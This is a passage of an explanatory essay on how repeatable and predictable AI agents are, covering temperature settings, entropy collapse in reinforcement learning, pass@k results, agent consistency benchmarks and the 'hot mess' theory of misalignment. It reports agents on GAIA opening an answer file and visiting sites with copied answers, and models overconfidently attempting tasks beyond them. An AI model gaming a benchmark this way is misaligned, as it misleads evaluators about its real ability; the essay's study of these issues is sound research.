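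The median standard deviation in the Bjarnason study was 1.5 points. With that much noise, a researcher must run each agent through the benchmark about nine times to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points between agents, and 36 times for a difference of 1 point. Many published comparisons run each agent only once.

The averaging also fails if something affects many tasks at once. If a slow server makes 50 tasks time out on the same afternoon, the score drops by up to 10 points, and the formula above doesn't account for this. Running the tasks on several days would at least reveal the problem.

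### What temperature 0 does to success

People often set the temperature to 0 because they want an agent to be dependable. In the Bjarnason study this did not make scores any steadier, and it made one model much worse. The table gives the average success rate and the standard deviation between passes:

| Model (recommended temperature) | Scaffold | At recommended temperature | At temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
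| DeepSWE-preview (1.0) | minimal | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview (1.0) | R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Qwen3-32B (0.6) | minimal | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B (0.6) | R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| Devstral-2 (0.2) | minimal | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 (0.2) | R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

At temperature 0, DeepSWE-preview lost about a third of its successes in the minimal scaffold and more than two-fifths in R2E-Gym. In R2E-Gym, it did worse than Qwen3-32B, the model it was built from with extra training for coding. Devstral-2 was essentially unchanged, but this is a weak test because its recommended temperature is already close to 0.

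Bjarnason and colleagues take the drop as evidence that random exploration helps DeepSWE-preview solve problems. The model may instead work badly at temperature 0 because its developers tuned it to run at temperature 1. For example, a model that always takes the likeliest token may keep repeating a failed command, whereas random sampling would eventually lead it to try something else. The success rates alone can't distinguish these explanations.

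In four of the six rows the standard deviation was higher at temperature 0, and in the other two it was the same. This is only weak evidence that temperature 0 makes scores less stable, because ten passes are too few to measure a standard deviation accurately. But a team that set DeepSWE-preview to temperature 0 to make it more predictable would have lowered its success rate by 11 to 15 points with no measured gain in stability.

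### Repeatable answers and new prompts

Suppose a company removes all these sources of variation by running the model on a batch-invariant server with a fixed seed and giving the agent a frozen copy of every tool. The agent will then do the same thing whenever it gets the same prompt, but the company still won't know what the agent will do with a prompt nobody has tried.

A hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters, is an extreme example. It always gives the same string for the same text, but changing one letter produces a new string that nobody can predict without running the function. Language models are much less sensitive, and a small change of wording usually doesn't alter the substance of the answer. But it can change the outcome of a near-tie, just as rounding can. Bjarnason and colleagues cite earlier studies in which changes to spacing, punctuation or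 capital letters substantially altered models' scores.

Repeatability lets a company rehearse a run on a copy of the environment, as long as the company knows the exact prompt. This could work for an agent that processes a fixed set of invoices overnight, but not for one that answers customers, because the company doesn't know what the next customer will ask.

Exact repeatability can hide a weakness. An agent might avoid deleting a database only because one token scores slightly higher than another at a crucial step. Repeated runs on an ordinary server would sometimes delete the database and alert the testers. If the server is repeatable, every test run succeeds, but a customer who words the request slightly differently could still trigger the deletion. Testers can find such weaknesses by varying the prompt instead of repeating it.

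Benchmark scores can vary with the choice of tasks even when the system is fully repeatable. On such a system, an agent that solves 34.4% of 500 tasks will solve the same tasks on every pass, so the standard deviation between passes is zero. Across new sets of 500 tasks drawn from the same source, its score would still have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points.

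## How training for higher scores changes the range of a model's behaviour

How much two runs differ depends on the probabilities a model gives to possible next tokens, which it learns in training. Developers first train a base model to imitate a huge amount of text. They then often train it further with reinforcement learning on problems that a program can grade, such as mathematics questions with known answers or coding tasks with tests. The model attempts each problem several times, and the training algorithm makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely.

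### A model with four possible answers

Suppose a model gives one of four answers to a question. A and B are both correct, and C and D are wrong. A standard form of reinforcement learning changes the score $z_a$ behind each answer's probability $p_a$ by

$$\Delta z_a = \eta\, p_a\,(r_a - \bar r)$$

where $r_a$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\bar r$ is the current success rate, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. With $\eta = 4$, much larger than in real training, three updates have this effect:

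| Updates | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) | D (wrong) | Success rate | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 50.0% | 1.85 bits |
| 1 | 67.9% | 9.3% | 12.6% | 10.2% | 77.2% | 1.41 bits |
| 2 | 82.8% | 6.7% | 5.6% | 4.9% | 89.5% | 0.93 bits |
| 3 | 88.3% | 5.2% | 3.4% | 3.1% | 93.5% | 0.70 bits |

The success rate rises and the entropy falls, as expected. But answer B loses about half its probability even though it is always correct. The model gives answer A four times as often at the start, so training raises A's score four times as much as B's.

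Entropy can also rise. If B were the only correct answer, the first update would increase its probability from 10% to 15% and the entropy from 1.85 to 1.92 bits. Entropy would fall only after B began to dominate.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derive the general rule for small updates:

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log p_a,\; p_a (r_a - \bar r)\big)$$

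Training lowers a model's entropy when the answers it was already more likely to give tend to be the better ones. This is usually the case, because a base model is right more often than chance on the problems developers choose for training.

### The relation between reward and entropy

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and coding problems. When they did nothing to preserve entropy, it fell almost to zero, which researchers call entropy collapse. Scores rose quickly and then levelled off. In runs of 2,400 steps, an average of 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in score occurred in the first 200 steps.

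One formula fitted the results of all these runs:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

Here $R$ is accuracy on test problems, $H$ is the average entropy per token in nats, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the model and its training data. Entropy can't go below zero, so the formula implies a maximum score of $b - a$. For example, if $a$ is 0.20 and $b$ is 0.65, the model scores 32% at an entropy of 0.5, 43% at 0.1, and a maximum of 45% at zero.

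The formula also makes the average score easy to forecast. Cui and colleagues used only the first 36 training steps of a group of Qwen models to predict their scores over the next 200 steps, with a typical error of about one percentage point. Rate-level prediction like this doesn't require foreseeing the model's answer to any particular problem.

The ceiling applies only if developers let entropy fall to zero. Cui and colleagues found that a tiny share of tokens causes most of the decline. The covariance that drives entropy down averaged 5.65 for the top 0.02% of tokens, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. They proposed two remedies. Clip-Cov leaves some of these high-covariance tokens out of the update, while KL-Cov penalizes the model for changing their probabilities too much. KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times higher than ordinary training did, and it raised the 32-billion-parameter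 model's average score on mathematics benchmarks by 6.4 points.

In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) held a model's entropy near its level before training. The model's score on a mathematics competition kept rising and passed that of the same model trained normally. The correlation between entropy and average score ranged from −0.89 on a coding benchmark to +0.63 on a test of following instructions. So the formula describes what happens under one common way of training, not a general law that a model must give up variety to become more capable. Cui and colleagues themselves say that it may not be universal.

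### What many attempts reveal

A success rate measured with one attempt per problem can't show whether a model has lost solutions it used to find occasionally. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares base models with their reinforcement-trained versions by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128.

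On a single problem, a higher success rate raises pass@k for every k. The curves can cross only if training raises the success rate on some problems and lowers it on others. Suppose a base model solves each of nine problems 60% of the time and a tenth, which needs an unusual method, 5% of the time. Training raises the nine to 90% and cuts the tenth to 0.1%. The average score on one attempt rises from 54.5% to 81%, but pass@100 falls from 99.9% to 91% because the trained model rarely uses the method the tenth problem needs.

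Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, measured the crossing in detail. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems:

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Training focused on rarely solved problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
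| 4 | 83.8% | 84.6% | 86.3% |
| 8 | 88.2% | 86.6% | 89.4% |
| 64 | 94.0% | 91.0% | 94.8% |
| 256 | 96.2% | 93.0% | 96.6% |

Their explanation is that most training is on problems the model can already solve. Each problem typically gets eight attempts per round. A model that solves a problem in one of eight attempts on average is practically certain to solve it at least once in 256. More training on that problem can't increase pass@256, but it still shifts probability towards the solutions the model already produces most often.

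The timing supports this. On two harder benchmarks, the base model averaged about 26% on pass@1 and about 80% on pass@256. After five passes through the training problems, the averages were 37.3% and 75.2%. Another 15 passes left pass@1 almost unchanged at 37.7% but lowered pass@256 to 70.6%. About half of the narrowing therefore came with almost no gain in capability. The method in the last column of the table avoids the narrowing by concentrating on problems the model rarely or never solves, but its pass@1 is about two points lower.

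Low entropy only partly explains the narrowing. Yue and colleagues raised the temperature of a trained model until its entropy matched the base model's, and it still did worse than the base model at large k. This makes sense because a higher temperature makes all unlikely tokens more likely, not just the ones that lead to the lost solutions.

### Whether training adds anything new

Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it already had, without giving it new ones. One early reply, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), proposed a stricter measure that counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, since a model given hundreds of attempts can sometimes reach the right number by luck. Luck probably doesn't explain most of the base models'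 success, though. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind 25 school mathematics problems that a base model solved in less than 5% of its attempts, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The same pattern appeared in coding, where passing all the tests by guessing is very hard.

Longer training, however, can give a model new strategies. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of symbols according to fixed rules, so that they could check every step. The hardest problems were too long to solve one rule at a time within the model's output limit. The base model solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, the model reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts, because it had learned valid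 shortcuts that combine several rules. These shortcuts became its most common kind of step only after about 12,500 training iterations, so a shorter experiment would have missed most of the effect. By the end of training, the model mostly reused shortcuts it had found earlier.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found both effects in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Training on mathematics usually lowered pass@1024 on mathematics benchmarks, but on a planning task that the base model rarely solved, pass@1024 rose from 34% to 51%. They also sorted 16 answers to each of 240 questions by method, and found that the average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. On one coding question, the base model used three methods, while the trained model used the same one all 16 times.

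Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that was missing from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Some of these methods may not be new, since a method the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

Large developers report lasting gains, but their evidence on variety is weaker. Meta said in April 2026 that pass@1 and pass@16 both rose steadily as it trained its Muse Spark model, and took this as a sign that the model had become more reliable without losing diversity. However, these figures come from the training problems, and 16 attempts may be too few to show a loss. They are enough in the ten-problem example, where pass@16 falls from about 96% to 90%, but they wouldn't show the loss if the base model had used the lost method much more rarely, say once in 1,000 attempts.

 

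### Sameness in open-ended answers

Mathematics problems have right answers, so some convergence is desirable. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 requests with no single right answer, such as writing a motto or a metaphor. Each model answered each request 50 times at temperature 1. The researchers compared answers using a similarity score that is close to 1 for texts with nearly the same meaning. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82, and two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

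*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these scores exaggerate the sameness. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, about 0.1 to 0.2. But two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that such pairs typically score 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20% to 32% of them exceed 0.8. The original answers exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains.

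When they asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. Time was one of the least varied of their 12 topics, though, and nobody has measured how often people would also choose a river. Prompt wording also affects variety. The most effective prompts lowered the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%.

Neither study compared models before and after reinforcement learning, so the sameness may come from shared training text or from other stages of training.

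### A narrower range and a foreseeable answer

A narrower distribution of answers helps an observer who knows which answer is most likely. In the four-answer example, someone who has seen many of the model's answers can guess A and be right 88% of the time after training, up from 40%. Someone who has seen none of its answers and can't solve the problem has no reason to guess A. They may correctly expect the model to succeed without knowing what it will write, like the spectator watching Deep Blue.

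Training for higher scores makes outcomes easier to predict from past attempts. Yue and colleagues found that it increased both the number of problems a model almost always solved and the number it never solved in their samples. For open-ended requests, an observer may be able to predict a model's answer from another company's model, which will often suggest the same idea.

A model's exact outputs remain unpredictable even after training narrows its behaviour. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 per token over 250 training steps, by which time it had stopped exploring. If these figures are in nats, the typical probability of any particular 500-token output rose from about $10^{-41}$ to about $10^{-15}$, which is still far too low for anyone to predict the text word for word.

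As a model's answers become more uniform, its confidence can become a less reliable indicator of whether they are correct. Jin and colleagues found that training made a model assign higher probabilities to both its correct and incorrect answers, and narrowed the gap between the two probabilities. An overseer who checks only the answers to which the model assigns low probabilities would then miss more errors.

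Knowing what a developer trained a model to do isn't enough to predict how it will behave on other tasks. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model's score rose while the other's fell.

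## Repeated-run tests of models at different capability levels

Reinforcement learning can make a model more consistent across runs as its scores rise. Strong models may still be no more consistent than weak ones when they work as agents, since a run may take dozens of steps in a changing environment. Researchers have tested this by giving models of different strengths the same tasks several times each.

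### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models on two benchmarks. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the models between March 2024 and May 2026. The first benchmark, GAIA, has 165 questions that most people can answer but that take several steps of web browsing, file reading or calculation. The second, τ-bench, simulates customer service at an airline. The agent talks to a simulated passenger, follows the airline's rules and changes bookings in a database. It succeeds only if the database ends up in the right state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26.

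According to the paper, each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers set the temperature to 0 where they could, which leaves causes such as rounding and server load for any variation between those models' runs. Reasoning models don't offer that setting, so they ran at their defaults. This makes the comparison uneven, because the six reasoning models may have drawn tokens at random while the other nine did not.

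Outcome consistency is the average of $(2\hat p - 1)^2$ over tasks, as described earlier. Trajectory consistency combines two scores. The first compares how often each type of action occurs in two runs, ignoring order. The second is based on the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one list of actions into the other, divided by the length of the longer list. For example, the runs "search, open, search, open" and "search, search, open, open" score 1 on the first because they have the same mix of actions, and 0.5 on the second because it takes two changes to turn one list of four into the other.

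Resource consistency depends on how much costs, running times and numbers of calls vary between runs of the same task:

$$C_{\text{res}} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} \frac{\sigma_r}{\mu_r}\Big)$$

Here $R$ is the set of resources, and $\sigma_r$ and $\mu_r$ are the standard deviation and the mean of resource $r$. If resource use typically varies by 25% of its mean, the score is about 0.78. An agent's overall consistency is the average of its outcome, trajectory and resource scores.

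The paper defines predictability as how accurately the agent judges its own success. After each task, the agent rates its confidence that it succeeded from 0 to 100, and its predictability score is 1 minus the Brier score of those ratings. The robustness score compares the agent's normal success rate with its success rate when the researchers reword the instructions, change data formats or make tools fail. Overall reliability is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness.

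### Two years of progress

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the current scores. These are the averages over both benchmarks for three of the models:

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 16.7% | 46.7% | 71.1% |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Predictability (own forecast) | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
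| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

GPT-5.5 solves more than four times as many tasks as Claude 3 Haiku but is no more consistent. More generally, Rabanser and colleagues found that success rates rose steeply over 24 months while overall reliability rose only slightly. They also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

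Nearly all of GPT-5.5's lead in reliability comes from its stated confidence, and this is partly a side effect of capability. An agent that always claims to be 100% sure gets a predictability score equal to its success rate, so its score rises as it solves more tasks. A better baseline is an agent that always states its average success rate. On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku succeeds 20.5% of the time and GPT-5.5 succeeds 79.5% of the time, and this baseline would score 0.837 for either model. GPT-5.5 scored 0.844 and Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.380. GPT-5.5's stated confidence is much closer to its overall success rate than Claude 3 Haiku's is, but it predicts the results only slightly better than stating the average every time.

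The researchers also checked how often an agent had rated a success above a failure, where guessing would score 0.5. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 scored 0.72 and Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.41. On GAIA there was almost no progress, with GPT-5.5 at 0.76 and Claude 3 Haiku at 0.73. The most accurate agent of all scored only 0.57 there, so its ratings give users little help in deciding which answers to check.

Errors in a benchmark can also make an agent look overconfident. Rabanser and colleagues found clearly better calibration on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set of 50, because a faulty answer key penalizes agents for confident, correct answers.

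For all 15 agents, the mix of actions was more alike from run to run than the order of actions. The researchers conclude that agents reliably choose similar actions but that their planning is unstable. But some of the difference comes from how the two scores are calculated. If one run has five searches and five page visits, and another has six and four, the mix scores above 0.99, but the order can't score more than 0.9 because at least one of the ten actions must differ.

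Most agents coped well with broken tools and altered data formats, but rewording the instructions hurt their performance more. On GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku kept 66% of its usual success rate after rewording, GPT-5.2 kept 73% and GPT-5.5 kept 91%. These figures may understate the effect of rewording, because an agent that solves the same number of tasks as before scores 100% even if they are different tasks.

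Rule-breaking became much rarer. On τ-bench, a language model judge found that Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of tasks, compared with 6% for GPT-5.5. Violations included refunding the wrong amount and failing to check a customer's identity. The judge can make mistakes, but a gap that large is probably real. An airline could therefore be more confident about what GPT-5.5 won't do, even though its runs are no more alike overall.

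### How success rates affect the consistency score

The formula $(2\hat p - 1)^2$ gives 0.64 for a task that an agent solves 10% of the time, 0 at 50%, and 0.64 at 90%. A model that improves from 10% to 50% on every task therefore goes from fairly consistent to as inconsistent as possible, and it must reach 90% to be as consistent as it was at 10%.

Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of raw accuracy, but their normalization doesn't achieve this for outcome consistency. It divides the variance between runs, $\hat p(1-\hat p)$, by 0.25, the largest value that the variance can have:

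$$1 - \frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{0.25} = (2\hat p - 1)^2$$

Dividing by a constant puts the score on a scale from 0 to 1 without adjusting for how often the agent succeeds. The paper's appendix still describes the method from an earlier version, which divided by the largest variance possible at the agent's own success rate. That method can't work on a single task, because the success rate determines the variance of a pass-or-fail result. Princeton University explains that the old formula gave every task with mixed results a score of 0, whether the agent solved it four times out of five or twice. Outcome-consistency scores from the preprint are therefore too low.

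It is possible to adjust for success across a whole benchmark. If an agent had the same chance of success, $A$, on every task, its outcome consistency would be $(2A-1)^2$ over many runs. The adjusted score is how far the agent gets from that baseline towards 1:

$$\frac{C_{\text{out}} - (2A-1)^2}{1 - (2A-1)^2}$$

This is also the share of the variation in results that comes from which task the agent got rather than from luck in a particular run. It is the more useful number for forecasting the next result from earlier ones.

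The table applies this formula to the scores on Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, on Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and on the matching pages for GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku:

| Benchmark | Agent | Success rate | Outcome consistency | Baseline | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Claude 3 Haiku | 12.9% | 0.84 | 0.55 | 64% |
| GAIA | GPT-5.2 | 33.2% | 0.58 | 0.11 | 53% |
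| GAIA | GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.07 | 57% |
| GAIA | Most accurate agent | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.34 | 76% |
| τ-bench | Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.35 | 63% |
| τ-bench | GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.04 | 79% |
| τ-bench | GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.35 | 74% |

On GAIA, the unadjusted score is high for the weakest agent, low for the two in the middle and high again for the strongest, as the formula implies. The adjustment cuts Claude 3 Haiku's lead over GPT-5.5 from 24 points to 7 and puts the most accurate agent clearly ahead of both. Much of the apparent consistency of weak models therefore comes from failing regularly. Rabanser and colleagues also found that some agents became more consistent across GAIA's three difficulty levels as the questions got harder, probably because they nearly always got the harder ones wrong.

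Small differences on τ-bench mean little because there are only 26 tasks. If a model goes from always solving one task to only sometimes solving it, its unadjusted score drops by 0.02 to 0.04, which is the whole gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

A small number of runs also inflates the score. An agent that flips a coin on every task scores 0.2 on average over five runs, since five results can't split evenly. Some of the published scores may come from even fewer runs. The three success rates on τ-bench are all multiples of 1/78, which fits three attempts at each of 26 tasks. With three attempts, the coin-flipping agent would average 0.33.

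Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a task. Trajectory scores test this better because they are not mathematically tied to the success rate. On GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.78 for consistency in its mix of actions and 0.55 for consistency in their order, slightly above GPT-5.5's 0.71 and 0.53, as the suggestion predicts. But on τ-bench, GPT-5.5 scored much higher, with 0.88 and 0.82 against Haiku's 0.76 and 0.61. Knowing more methods may make a model vary more only on tasks that can be solved in several ways.

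### Structured and open-ended tasks

GPT-5.5's overall consistency is 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA, according to Princeton University's *Agent* page for the model. Judging from its resource scores, its costs and running times typically varied by about 17% of their mean on τ-bench and about half on GAIA. The customer-service work in τ-bench would therefore be much easier to budget for.

Over the two years, reliability has improved moderately on τ-bench but hardly changed on GAIA. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, the success rate on GAIA almost doubled, but overall consistency rose only from 0.59 to 0.61.

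One likely reason is that τ-bench gives the agent a few fixed tools and a database that responds the same way every time. Even if the agent interprets a request slightly differently, it has only a few valid ways to handle a booking. On GAIA, a different reading of the question can lead to a different web search, which may change everything the agent sees afterward. Higher success rates on τ-bench don't fully explain the difference, because GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 also have higher adjusted scores there, though Claude 3 Haiku's are about the same on both benchmarks.

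This supports the idea that a narrow task scope makes a capable agent more repeatable, but the two benchmarks differ in too many other ways for this to be proof. For example, web pages can change between runs, while the simulated airline does not.

Agents could also cheat on GAIA. When the Princeton team audited its scaffold, it found that the agent could open a file containing the correct answers. The file paths given to the agent also included the benchmark's name, and agents had often gone straight to websites with copies of the answers. An agent that finds the answers in some runs but not in others will look inconsistent for reasons unrelated to its ability. The team closed these loopholes for the final version of the study.

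### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

An agent that succeeds every time is also perfectly consistent, and it would be right to report full confidence every time. One might therefore expect reliability to improve as models become more capable, without separate work on it.

Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent but think it matters little in practice. Agents are still far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep designing harder ones. Until an agent is perfect, its owner can't tell from its success rate whether it fails on the same tasks every time, which would make the failures easier to fix or avoid.

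On GAIA, GPT-5.2 solves 33.2% of the questions with an outcome consistency of 0.58, while another agent in the study solves 30.8% with an outcome consistency of 0.73. Their adjusted scores are 53% and 68%, respectively, so past results are a noticeably better guide to how the second agent will perform, even though it is slightly less capable than GPT-5.2.

The reply is convincing for the hardest work that people give to agents but weaker for any particular job. If an agent correctly processes 99% of a company's invoices, its outcome consistency on them is at least 0.96. The company has no reason to care about a harder benchmark, but it still needs to know how much damage the errors in the remaining 1% can do.

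### 8,000 runs of four models

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, measured consistency in a way that doesn't depend directly on success, by counting how many different sequences of actions an agent takes. The agents answered 200 questions from HotpotQA, a collection in which each answer requires facts from more than one document. They had three tools, which let them search for documents, read one, and submit an answer. Four models attempted every question ten times at temperature 0.7, for a total of 8,000 runs:

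| Model | Correct answers | Different action sequences in ten runs | Correct with one or two sequences | Correct with four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 2.3 | 86.4% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 2.4 | 85.9% | 53.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7% | 4.2 | 82.3% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 3.2 | 86.5% | 41.2% |

Claude was both the most accurate model and the most consistent, the opposite of what the Princeton team often found. But with only four models, the same model would rank first on both measures a quarter of the time by chance. The rest of the two rankings also differ, since Llama was less consistent than Gemini but slightly more accurate.

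Llama's runs also diverged earlier. By the second step, they had taken different actions on half of the questions, compared with 4% to 6% for Claude and GPT-5. Early divergence matters because the first search largely determines which documents the agent goes on to read.

Mehta then gave the four models 50 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with five runs each. The number of steps varied by 18% of its mean for Claude, 30% for GPT-5, 47% for Gemini and 69% for Llama. Step counts on HotpotQA had ranked the models in the same order, so a tendency to vary may carry over between kinds of work. Mehta reports success rates for only ten of these tasks, too few to say whether the more consistent models also succeeded more often at programming.

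### Difficulty as a common cause

All four models did much better on questions where they took only one or two different paths. Taking more paths may cause mistakes, but harder questions could also lead to both more paths and more mistakes. Suppose an agent usually takes two paths on easy questions and gets 95% of them right, but usually takes five on hard questions and gets 50% right. Its accuracy will be much higher on questions with few paths, even if the number of paths makes no difference among equally difficult questions.

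To check this, Mehta estimated each question's difficulty from how often the four models answered it correctly. Among the 132 easiest questions, the gap in accuracy between consistent and inconsistent questions shrank from 45 points to 17 for Gemini, from 33 to 7 for GPT-5, and from 18 to 11 for Llama. Claude's 26-point gap disappeared. So difficulty explains much of the link, and possibly all of it for Claude, although Claude got nearly all the easy questions right, which left little room for a gap. The check may also slightly overstate how much difficulty explains, because each model's own results make up a quarter of the difficulty estimate.

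A small test with different temperatures also suggests that variety isn't the main cause of mistakes. On 20 questions, Claude and Gemini took a single sequence of actions in all five runs at temperature 0, compared with about two different sequences at temperature 0.7, but neither was more accurate at temperature 0.

The cause matters less to someone who only wants to forecast whether an answer is right, because a question is probably hard for an agent that takes five different paths to answer it. Mehta simulated a rule that accepts an answer only when three runs agree. For Llama, Claude and GPT-5, 87% to 88% of the accepted answers were right, up from 74% to 82% for a single run, but the rule accepted answers to only 54% to 62% of the questions. The rule barely helped Gemini, whose accuracy rose from 72% to 73%.

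Rerunning an agent also separated wrong answers from right ones better than asking it how sure it was. Mehta tested both signals on 100 questions, using a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Agreement between runs scored 0.65 to 0.74 for the three models in this comparison, and stated confidence scored 0.48 to 0.55. The stated confidence of the Princeton team's GAIA agents mostly scored higher than that, so the advantage of rerunning may be smaller on other tasks.

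### Consistent mistakes

Agreement between runs can't reveal a mistake that the agent makes every time. On 10% of the questions, Claude took no more than two different paths and its most common answer was wrong. These were 61% of the questions on which its most common answer was wrong. For Llama, the least consistent model, the figures were 5.5% and 25%.

Taking a majority vote over three runs raised accuracy by at most two points, because an agent that searches for the wrong person at the start will often do so again in the next run and reach the same wrong conclusion.

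Some of these mistakes were grading errors. Among the hardest questions, about 30% of the consistent answers marked wrong were correct but differed slightly in form from the answer key, such as "Kelly Osbourne" instead of "Kelly Lee Osbourne". One person judged which answers were correct, so the exact share is uncertain, but most of the mistakes were genuine.

Someone who has the correct answers can test an agent to find its consistent mistakes and then predict them very well. Without a test, people tend to predict mistakes from how hard a task looks. *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) found this to be a poor guide. José Hernández-Orallo, one of the researchers, said in the Universitat Politècnica de València's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* that the models' performance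 did not match people's sense of a task's difficulty. The models also tended to attempt tasks beyond them when they should have declined.

Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures from models that were new at the time, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They picked the examples by hand, so the collection can't show how common such failures were, and much stronger models have since replaced the ones they used. But the problem doesn't depend on randomness, because a model could fail on the same easy-looking task in every run, and a supervisor who checked only hard-looking tasks would never notice.

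## Whether failures become more random as models grow

An agent may fail a task in the same way every time, or fail it in some runs and solve it in others. Consistency scores count successes and failures together, so they don't show which kind of failure is becoming more common. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) looked only at errors, measuring how much of a model's error varies between attempts and whether that share grows as models become more capable. Their hypothesis came from an essay that co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein had published three years earlier.

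### The essay and its survey

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposes a "hot mess theory", which holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, meaning that less of their behaviour serves one stable set of goals. People, for example, are the smartest animals, yet they change their minds and sabotage their own plans. A common fear about advanced AI is that a superintelligent system will pursue a slightly wrong goal so single-mindedly that it causes a catastrophe. Sohl-Dickstein points out that this fear assumes a very intelligent system will also be very coherent. In a footnote, he predicts that when a superintelligent AI does something unwanted, the cause will mostly be variance (unpredictable behaviour) rather than bias (reliably pursuing something other than what people intended).

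To test the idea, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 scientists with backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them listed a total of 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. None of them knew the hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and machine learning models alike, entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

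The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein calls the results suggestive rather than definitive. He also writes that clever behaviour may only look incoherent. For example, a crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so because people understand fewer of the crow's actions.

In a discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter goes further and argues that a more general agent has more goals and more ways to reach them. Its next step is therefore harder to predict from its goals, and an observer may call it incoherent. If that is right, the raters had the same difficulty as a spectator watching Deep Blue, and the survey mostly measured how hard they found each entity to predict rather than how random its behavior was.

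Another commenter suspects that the pattern comes from how the organisations on the list were chosen. Organisations that are neither clever nor well coordinated rarely become famous, so famous ones that lack one quality will tend to have the other, even if the two are unrelated among organisations in general.

### Splitting an error in two

The 2026 study replaces these opinions with a calculation. For each question, it splits a model's average error into two parts:

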